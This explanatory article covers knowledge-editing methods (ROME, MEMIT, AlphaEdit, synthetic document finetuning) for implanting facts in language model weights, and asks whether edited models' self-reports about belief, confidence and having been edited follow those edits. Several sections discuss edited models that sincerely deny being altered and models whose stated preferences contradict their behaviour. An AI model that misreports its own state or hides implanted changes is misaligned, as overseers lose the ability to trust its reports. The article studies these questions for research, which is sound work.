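# Does a language model's account of its own knowledge follow edits to its weights?

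## How can a single fact be changed in a language model's weights?

Knowledge editing means changing what a language model answers about one chosen fact while leaving its other answers alone. The methods described here do this by altering the model's weights. Researchers began working on this because models learn errors in training and go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive. Developers can also implant a fact by training a model on many generated documents written as if it were true, which is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Trying to remove knowledge from a model is called unlearning.

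A language model also produces statements about its own knowledge, called self-reports. A user can ask it where the Eiffel Tower is, and then how sure it is, why it gave that answer, or whether anyone has altered it. After an edit, these self-reports may or may not change to match. To see why they might not, it helps to know what an edit does to the model's weights.

### Weights, layers and activations

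A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it then outputs a token probability, which is the probability it assigns to that token coming next. A model that has learned where the Space Needle is gives "Seattle" a high probability after "The Space Needle is in downtown".

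Most language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights that is used in much of this research, has 48 layers. At each layer, the model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text. The model recomputes these vectors, called activations, for each prompt, while its weights stay the same. Within a layer, an attention module carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward module processes each token's vector separately. Each module adds its output to the token's existing vector.

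Finetuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples to make the desired outputs more likely. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses an inner width, or rank, of 8. At that rank, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable numbers.

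Researchers also read a model's activations, most often with a linear probe, a tool that dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and uses it to classify the input, for instance as a true or false statement. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples without changing the model. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) counted this among the method's main weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers*, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists it.

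### Feed-forward layers as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward module has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix turns a token's vector into a longer, intermediate vector, and the second turns that back into one of the original length. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed interpreting the module as a memory, in which each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is a value that makes certain next words more likely.

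To test the idea, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, found the 25 stretches of training text that activated each key most strongly, and showed them to graduate students. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a value favoured most matched the word following its key's top example up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small share. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, so these results don't suggest that each fact has its own neuron.

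Knowledge editing relies on a variant of this view. It treats the whole intermediate vector as the key, k, and the second matrix, W, as the table that returns a value, v = Wk. When the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", k identifies the subject, and v carries what the model has stored about it, including its city. Attention modules in later layers then pick out the property the prompt is about. If this is roughly right, a researcher can change the answer by changing the value W returns for that one key.

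### ROME, step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called rank-one model editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME was the first of the locate-and-edit methods that the rest of this section covers, and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) still calls these methods a major paradigm. Suppose the aim is to edit a model so that it gives Paris as the Space Needle's location.

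To find which layer to edit, the researchers used a procedure they named causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a single activation from the normal run, and measure how much of the probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The activations that helped most were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring one at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At that same token, restoring feed-forward outputs across several consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. So ROME edits a feed-forward module in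 a middle layer.

To compute the key k\*, the researchers feed the model short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and average the intermediate vectors at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key depend more on the subject than on the words before it.

**Optimising the value v\*.** The next step is to find a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the module returned it at that token. Gradient descent, which is also used in training, adjusts the vector in small steps to raise the probability of "Paris" after the factual prompt. It also keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The model's weights don't change during this search.

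**Changing the weights.** The last step makes W return v\* when it receives k\*:

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where L = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here W is the module's second matrix before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix after it. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that ordinary text produces. C describes the directions in which keys commonly point, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised T turns columns into rows. L is a column vector. Its numerator is the difference between the wanted value and the value W currently returns, and its denominator is a number that scales the change to close that gap exactly.

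Among all matrices that return v\* for k\*, the formula finds the one with the smallest squared error on the pairs already stored. If W is the best fit to the old keys K and their values V, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the condition W′k\* = v\* with a Lagrange multiplier L gives W′C = VKᵀ + L(k\*)ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the update, (W′ − W)C = L(k\*)ᵀ, and the condition then determines L. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

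For a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W initially maps every key to itself. Let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1).

- The denominator is 1, so L = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
- The edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).
- The edited key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended.
- The key (0, 1), at right angles to the edited one, still returns (0, 1).
- The key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4).

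That last change is an unintended result of the algebra, because any other key k receives the fraction (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* of the edit, which is 0.6 here. If (0.6, 0.8) were the key for another tower in Seattle, the edit would also have moved that tower's stored location part of the way towards Paris. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for subjects' keys to differ, and C⁻¹ reduces the change in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. But an edit to one subject still affects others with similar keys.

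When the denominator is very small, L becomes very large. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first token of the prompt. The size of the weight change exceeded its normal range by three orders of magnitude, and this single edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fiftyfold.

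### What an edit reaches, and what it misses

Spillover depends on how close two keys are, which is a poor guide to how close they are in meaning. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an edit that made GPT-2 say cheese came from cow's dung instead of milk. The model still associated "fromage" with milk, but "milk" became less likely for cheddar, feta and other cheeses, in some tests by enough to change the answer. The post also reports that edits worked in only one direction. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote fluently about a Roman tower as long as the prompt named it, but a prompt that described Rome's sights without the name brought up the Colosseum. Meng and colleagues had already stated this limit, noting that "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

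Such gaps added to a wider doubt about whether the edited weights hold knowledge at all. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same editing techniques work on grammar, such as whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, and that calling those patterns knowledge is an oversimplification. In their tests, ROME also failed on symmetry (if Canada's capital is Rome, then Rome should be the capital of Canada) and on synonyms.

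The evidence for the locating step is weaker than for the editing step. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and compared where causal tracing located each fact with where ROME could change it. The two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked at nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. The relation may vary with the type of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and found that tracing matched the best layers for editing closely in one model (a correlation of 0.98) and loosely in another (0.33).

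Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, the old fact may still be stored in the model. One example from Benz and colleagues is consistent with this. In unedited GPT-2 XL, a word tied to South Africa first entered the ten likeliest continuations of "Elon Musk was born in" at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the likeliest continuation at layer 24. One prompt in one old model is weak evidence, but because the answer appeared 15 layers earlier, the model does not seem to recall the edited fact the way it recalls an ordinary one.

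### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time, and repeated edits to the same matrix pile up. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, writes thousands of facts in one pass and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact the method first finds the activation that would produce the new answer if it appeared at the last of these layers. It then works upwards. Layer 3 receives a change meant to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 takes the rest. Within each layer the update is

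Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the matrix added to W, K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the gaps between the values wanted and those W returns now, and C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a constant that sets how heavily old associations count. ROME forces its one new pair to hold exactly. MEMIT instead looks for the best compromise between new pairs and old. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J on zsRE, a set of question-and-answer facts, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, against 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

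*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses MEMIT's method but restricts the directions in which the weights can change. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions those keys don't use, called their null space. A projection matrix P then removes everything outside those directions from the update Δ. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, the edited weight matrix gives the same output as before for every key in K₀.

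Protecting one key can shift the change onto another, as the small example from above shows. Suppose we want to protect the key (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). If the edit is confined to that direction and must still send (1, 0) to (0, 1), W′ has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). (This leaves out a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep changes small.) The key (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0.6, 0.8), as it did before any edit. But (0, 1), which was not protected and which ROME's update left alone, now returns (0.75, 0.25).

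In a real model the protection is also approximate, because the stored keys leave hardly any direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main editing scores. The scores stayed stable up to 3,000 successive edits, the most tested in the original paper, but declined after about 5,000.

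### How researchers score an edit

Three tests have become standard, and Meng and colleagues built a dataset for them, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert.

- **Efficacy**: on the prompt used for the edit, does the model now give the new answer a higher probability than the old one?
- **Generalisation**: does the same hold for paraphrases of that prompt?
- **Specificity**: for similar subjects that the edit should not touch, does the old, correct answer still have the higher probability?

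Other papers call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality". The CounterFact scores in the table are percentages of prompts passed. The GPT-2 XL rows come from the ROME paper and are for models with a single edit. The rows for Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, come from the AlphaEdit paper and show scores after 2,000 successive edits.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
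|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, one layer finetuned | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Plain finetuning teaches the model the new fact but damages neighbouring facts. ROME does much better than finetuning on a single edit, but poorly after 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit protects the keys of other facts but still loses more than 20 points of specificity, which measures how well neighbouring facts are preserved.

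The scores also don't show how far the new answer leads the old one, since an edit passes whether "Paris" beats "Seattle" by 90 points or by one. Meng and colleagues reported these margins separately. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the new answer led by an average of 97.9 points on the editing prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases.

All three tests compare the probabilities of two answers about the outside world. None measures what the model says about how sure it is, where its answer comes from or whether anything about it has changed. ROME's search for v\* doesn't target these statements either. It rewards "Paris" and penalises changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. If an edited model's statements about itself change to match the new fact, that is a side effect of the edit.

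## What would it mean for a self-report to track an edit?

Suppose a researcher edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edit works perfectly. The model answers "Rome" however a user words the question, includes the tower in Roman sightseeing routes, and still places every other landmark correctly. If the user then asks about the model itself, some of its answers will be true and some false, and their truth has little to do with where the tower really is. A self-report is true if it matches the fact about the model that the question asks about.

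### Four kinds of self-report

A **content report** states what the model believes the fact to be. "I believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is a true report of a false belief, provided the model also treats the tower as being in Rome when it isn't asked about its beliefs. If it answers "Rome" to a direct question but gives directions to the tower from a Paris métro station, it has no single belief for the report to match.

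A **confidence report** states how sure the model is, for instance "I'm 95% sure". Researchers can compare it with token probability, which is the obvious choice, or with how often the model repeats an answer over many attempts. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) took the probabilities a model gives to sentences and words as the ground truth for what it knows about language. A confidence report can be true even when the answer is wrong, as when a model gives the wrong answer "Rome" a probability of 95% and says it is 95% sure. If a researcher inserts enough false facts, the model's calibration (the agreement between confidence and accuracy) therefore gets worse even if every confidence report is true.

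The truth of a **knowledge report**, such as "I know where the Eiffel Tower is" or "I don't know", depends on what "know" means. In ordinary speech nobody can know a falsehood, so the edited model would be wrong to claim that it knows. Research on editing and unlearning mostly needs a weaker sense, in which a model knows something if it holds an answer that it can produce. In that sense the claim is still true after the edit, and "I don't know" would become true only if someone removed Paris without replacing it. Knowledge reports may also use their own mechanisms. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites an earlier case study in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name seemed to run separately from those that retrieve facts about it. An edit could therefore change one without changing the other.

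A **change report** is a model's account of whether anyone altered its knowledge, and how. A model could be right that a fact was changed but wrong about which one. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that models are in roughly this position when researchers tamper with their activations, because they detect an anomaly but cannot reliably identify its content.

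Change reports are also the only ones about the model's past. Suppose two models have identical weights, but one learned "Rome" from bad training data and the other got it from an edit. They will answer every question identically, including "Has anyone edited you?", so one of them will answer that question wrongly. A change report can therefore be right by more than luck only if edits leave a trace in the weights that ordinary learning would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) similarly limits the term to mental states that are current or ended very recently. You can't know by introspection alone that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, though you may introspect a present memory of it. In the same way, an edited model could at most detect a present trace of the edit and infer the edit from that.

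### Right about the belief, wrong about its origin

No part of the editing procedure is designed to leave such a trace. Meng and colleagues' objective for ROME favours the new answer and preserves the model's representation of the tower as a tower, but no term in it rewards the model for keeping a record that its answer used to be different.

The specificity test creates a further problem for change reports. Before the edit, a model that answers "no" to "Has anyone altered what you know about the Eiffel Tower?" is right. A perfectly specific edit changes the model's answer about the tower's location and leaves its answers to other questions unchanged, including this one, so the model still answers "no", which is now false. By the usual standards, a flawless edit therefore produces a model that reports the new fact sincerely (the report matches the answer it uses elsewhere) and with full confidence,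 but denies the edit. The denial need not be a lie, since the model may contain no record that contradicts it.

People make mistakes of this kind too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes shoppers who chose a pair of stockings partly because of where it lay on the table. They knew which pair they preferred, but denied that its position had influenced them. Even a mechanism that monitored a model's internal states could miss such an influence because, as Singh and colleagues point out, it might represent what a state contains but not where the state came from.

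What a model says it does can also differ from what it does. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character's choices depended on five hidden, randomly drawn numbers, such as one for how much Gregor Samsa minds a noisy washing machine. The training data contained choices but never the numbers. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the numbers.

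At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its stated preferences correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. At a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. In smaller models, the reports never caught up with the change in behaviour. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights, the final correlation was negative, meaning the stated preferences tended to be the opposite of those implied by the choices.

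A model learned these preferences over thousands of training steps, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a single edited fact, but the suspected cause might. In the later checkpoint, the learned preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use it only if it is stored early enough. If the same is true of facts, the layer a researcher edits could affect which self-reports change along with the answer.

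### When does a report track an edit?

A self-report *tracks* an edit if it changes when, and only when, the state it describes changes, and in the right direction. Tracking therefore depends on what the model would have reported under other conditions. For example, it would report that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if a researcher left that fact unedited, and in Lisbon if she edited the model to place it there. One true report can't establish this. A model that always says "Yes, someone has edited me" is right about itself after every edit, but it would say the same thing if no one had edited it.

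Sometimes a report must stay the same to track an edit. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 97% before the edit and gives "Rome" 97% after it, its stated confidence shouldn't change. If "Rome" gets only 60%, its stated confidence should fall. In both cases, the change report should switch from "no" to "yes". Researchers therefore have to measure the state being reported before and after the edit to know whether and how a report should change.

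Researchers also need to ask about facts that nobody edited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher edits 100 facts, leaves another 100 untouched, and asks the model about each one whether anyone has altered it. The model flags 60 of the edited facts and 55 of the untouched ones. Without the untouched facts, the 60 flags would look like modest success. But only 52% of the 115 flagged facts carry an edit, and picking facts at random would give 50%. Whether a fact was edited is one bit of information here, and the model's flag provides about 0.002 of a bit. The five-point gap between the flag rates for edited and untouched facts may also be due to chance, because its standard error is about seven points.

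False alarms matter more when edits are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better model flags 60% of edited facts and only 1% of untouched ones, and that 100 of 100,000 facts have been edited. It flags 60 edited facts and 999 untouched ones, so about 94% of its flags are wrong.

A **sham edit** changes the same weights as a real edit, by the same amount, but stores no new fact. If the model flags sham edits as often as real ones, it is responding to damage rather than to the tower's new location. Lindsey ran a comparable check on activations by adding random vectors of matched size. An easier check is to ask an unrelated question while the disturbance is in place. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post that re-examines Lindsey's method in open models, uses questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" If the disturbance also pushes the model towards "yes" on that question, then a "yes"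 to "Did you detect anything?" is weak evidence that it detected the change.

Most editing experiments insert falsehoods, so a model could also score well without detecting any edit, by flagging claims that conflict with the rest of its knowledge, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. To rule this out, researchers can insert true facts that the model lacked, such as the result of an election held after its training ended, and can also ask about falsehoods it learned in ordinary training. A model that tracks edits should flag the election result but not the falsehoods from training, while one that only spots implausible claims will do the reverse.

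The remaining control is a second model that sees only the same outputs. Anyone who reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can guess that something went wrong, so an edited model that makes the same guess from its own earlier replies gives an overseer no extra information. Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that a model may predict itself best just because it is more similar to itself than to any other model, without having any inside information. They therefore compare it with near-identical models. For an edited model, the unedited copy is an unusually good match because the two differ only by the edit.

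Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made such comparisons after asking 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.28 with their own behaviour, and other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35 with the target model's behaviour. The self-reports had some predictive value, but no more than a generic description of an AI assistant. An edited model's self-report could also reflect general knowledge. If its training data included articles about knowledge editing, it might flag the Eiffel Tower as an edited fact because the articles use that example, whatever its own weights hold.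 Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned models on records of their own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the tuned models partly described their earlier versions. An edited model that still reports Paris as the tower's location would likewise be describing what it held before the edit.

### Would it count as introspection?

A self-report tracks an edit if it changes along with the state it describes. Many researchers also ask whether the model arrives at the report by introspection, but they define introspection differently, so the same Eiffel Tower report counts as introspection under some definitions but not others.

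*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the most permissive definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. This excludes imitation, such as Google's Gemini claiming that it had read a poem aloud several times while writing it, which it could not have done. But it includes a model's correct judgment of its sampling temperature, a setting for how random its word choices are, based on the style of its own text. If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its statement "I believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is therefore introspective, because the statement is accurate and the edited weights cause it. A report that its knowledge had changed would also qualify, even if the model inferred the change by rereading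 its replies and noticing that they placed a tower built for a Paris world's fair in Italy.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can report your fever accurately without introspecting. They require privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger, since you can tell you are hungry without watching yourself eat. A self-report passes their test if the process behind it is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same or less computation. The content report fails, since an outsider can ask "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and learn just as much with the same computation. A confidence report has a better chance. An outsider who sees only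 text might need 20 repeated answers to estimate how firmly the model holds to "Rome", while an accurate stated number would take only one. This advantage disappears if the outsider can read token probabilities directly.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given all of the first model's training data, does not. Oddly, this means that whether an edited model's report counts as introspection depends on how the edit was made. ROME changes weights without adding training data, so a second model with the full data would still expect "Paris", and the edited model's "I believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would count. If a researcher implants the same belief by synthetic document finetuning, the documents are part of the training data given to the second model, and the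 same sentence no longer counts. Binder and colleagues note that asking a model what it would output for a prompt is trivial, because it can ignore the framing and simply answer the prompt, so they ask about a property of the output instead, such as its second character. For the edited model, the question might be "Would your answer to this question name a capital city?"

Lindsey sets four criteria, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also adopts:

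- **Accuracy**: the description is correct.
- **Grounding**: it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- **Internality**: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation**: the model registers something about the state itself before reporting it, and does not merely put the state into words.

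A one-line "I believe it is in Rome" meets the first three criteria. Accuracy and grounding together come close to tracking. Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding inside their models by comparing the finetuned weights that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. The Eiffel Tower report falls short on metacognitive representation. Lindsey gives the example of a model stimulated until it is inclined to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because of that inclination. Completing "I believe the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" may involve no more than that. It would be better to ask a question that the stored fact alone cannot answer, such as "Is anything unusual about what you know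 of the Eiffel Tower?"

Singh and colleagues doubt that even a correct answer there would be enough to show introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring anything. They don't count such a rule as introspection, but its output would still track edits, so an overseer could use it to find them.

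An older argument in philosophy suggests that content reports don't require looking inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Evans, who observed in 1982 that to say whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world and not the state of your mind. Byrne turned this into a rule: "If P, believe that you believe that P." A model that follows this rule answers "Where do you believe the Eiffel Tower is?" by answering "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and putting "I believe" in front. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this introspection, because it detects no existing mental state. The rule makes content reports the easiest kind of self-report to get right after an edit, as long as the edit also works on questions phrased in terms of belief.

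The rule helps somewhat with confidence, since a model can weigh the evidence about the tower, and with knowledge, since it can check whether it produces an answer. It barely helps with change reports, because no fact about the Eiffel Tower establishes whether a researcher edited the model's weights. The closest thing to a clue is that placing the tower in Rome conflicts with everything else the model has learned about Paris, and the documents used in synthetic document finetuning could remove that conflict too.

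## Does an edited model give the new answer when asked what it remembers?

A model can report what it believes about the Eiffel Tower by answering the question about the tower. If it works this way, its reports of what it believes should change whenever its answers do. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang et al., 2026) tested this by asking edited models to choose between their original answer and the new one.

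They edited 1,000 facts from ZsRE in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions. Each edit was meant to correct a wrong answer. For example, the unedited model gave someone called Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit was meant to replace this with John Russell Hind. The researchers kept only facts on which the unedited model gave the same wrong answer twice, so its old answers were fairly stable. They compared three editing methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which learns by trial and reward how to change the weights) and UltraEdit (which needs no such training).

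### Teacher forcing

All three methods worked very well by the usual measure, but that measure relies on teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. A model normally writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those it has already written. If it starts with "Aubert", it can't go back and change the answer to "John Russell Hind". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct beginning at every step, whatever the model would have written itself. The model predicts the first token, then what follows "John", and then what follows "John Russell". Token-by-token scoring then gives credit for "Hind", which the model might guess from the first two names without connecting him to the asteroid. The evaluator also fixes where the answer ends, so the measure doesn't test whether the model would have stopped there.

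Teacher forcing raised even the unedited model's score from 18.1% to 45.7%, though that model had never been taught the new answers. Without teacher forcing, the edited models scored 18 to 31 points lower. The drop was larger in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where UltraEdit's score fell from 74.2% to 23.3%.

### The old and new answers side by side

In the self-assessment multiple-choice test, the model is given a question and replies with a letter to choose between its original answer and the new one. It is instructed to answer from its own memories or, in the full template, from "the given information and your own knowledge", where the information is left blank. One version of the test adds a third option, "I am uncertain / not sure".

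| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, % of facts | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the new answer, with teacher forcing | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Writes the new answer, without teacher forcing | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Chooses the new answer | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

After RLEdit, the model gave the new answer for 72.5% of the facts when it wrote freely, but for only 41.9% when it chose between the old and new answers. Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when an edited model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. If both percentages cover the same facts, the model must show surface compliance on at least 30.6% of them after RLEdit, and at least 21.2% after UltraEdit. After AlphaEdit the two rates are almost equal, so surface compliance may be rare, and it can't affect more than 20.6% of the facts.

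After RLEdit, the new answer was on average about 3,500 times as probable as the old one when the model answered the editing question directly (a difference of 8.17 in log-probability). But when asked what it remembered, the model picked the old answer more often than the new one, a failure that those token probabilities don't reveal.

Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit do worse on this test than the unedited model, but their table puts both slightly above it. The text probably describes a version with three answer options and the table a version with two, though the table doesn't state its format. In a separate check, the unedited model chose the new answer 38% to 41% of the time with two options, and 50% to 51% with "uncertain" added. The table's 33.7% is much closer to the two-option results. Alongside its comparison, the text also reports a surge in "uncertain" answers,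 which is possible only in the three-option version.

### Does the test measure belief or format?

Language models are known to favour multiple-choice answers in certain positions or with certain wordings. A model might therefore fail this test because it handles this format badly, regardless of what it knows about asteroids.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the prompt's format affected the answers, using three wordings and both orders of the options. Swapping the order changed the average by about two points, and the standard deviation across wordings was one to three points. These effects are small, but the tests covered only the unedited model, and an edit could make a model more sensitive to format. Adding the "uncertain" option made the unedited model choose the new answer 9 to 13 points more often, which is hard to explain if the choice expresses a settled belief. RLEdit's lead over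 the unedited model (8.2 points) and UltraEdit's (3.6 points) are both smaller than this effect, so neither is good evidence that the edit changed what the model reports.

AlphaEdit's lead is 45.7 points, far larger than any of these format effects, so a content report can follow an edit. This also answers part of the objection. A copy of the same model passed the same test after a different edit, so the format alone can't explain why the other two failed. A model that writes "Hind" but picks "Aubert" may have no single belief for the test to measure. That is still a problem for someone who relies on the model, because its answer depends on how they ask.

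The depth of the edited layers may affect what the model reports. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8 of the model's 32, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. This fits what Atkinson and colleagues suspect, that a model can put learned information into words only if it is stored in early enough layers. But the methods differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet run the same method at different depths and compared the reports.

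A true-or-false question doesn't require the model to choose among lettered options. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of nine locate-and-edit methods. They then told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and judge statements using only its own knowledge. One statement was that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is English.

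| AlphaEdit, % of facts | Llama-3-8B: writes new answer | Llama-3-8B: calls it true | Qwen2.5-7B: writes new answer | Qwen2.5-7B: calls it true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 31.2 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 70.9 | 82.4 | 47.3 |

On Llama, AlphaEdit had the highest true-or-false score of the nine methods on both datasets, and its results are close to the 79.4% from the multiple-choice test. On Qwen, the edited model answered "false" to most of the statements it had just learned to complete. The result on Llama also depended on which facts were tested, and the model answered "true" to only 33.5% of the new facts in a third dataset, MQuAKE. These figures are somewhat too low because Liu and colleagues left out facts that the model called true both before and after the edit, but counted a change from "true" to "false" as a failure.

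### A new answer to every question about the subject

An edited model may also give the new answer for the wrong reason. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) edited false facts into models, such as that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. They asked questions to which the new answer could not be right, such as "When was Microsoft founded?" In GPT-J, the average probability of the inserted answer on such questions rose from 0.6% before editing to 54.2% after a ROME edit, and the probability of the correct answer fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. The edit barely affected questions about other subjects, such as who founded Amazon, where the inserted answer had a probability of 2.5%.

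ROME's design makes this unsurprising, since the edited matrix returns the new value whenever the prompt names Microsoft, whatever the question is about.

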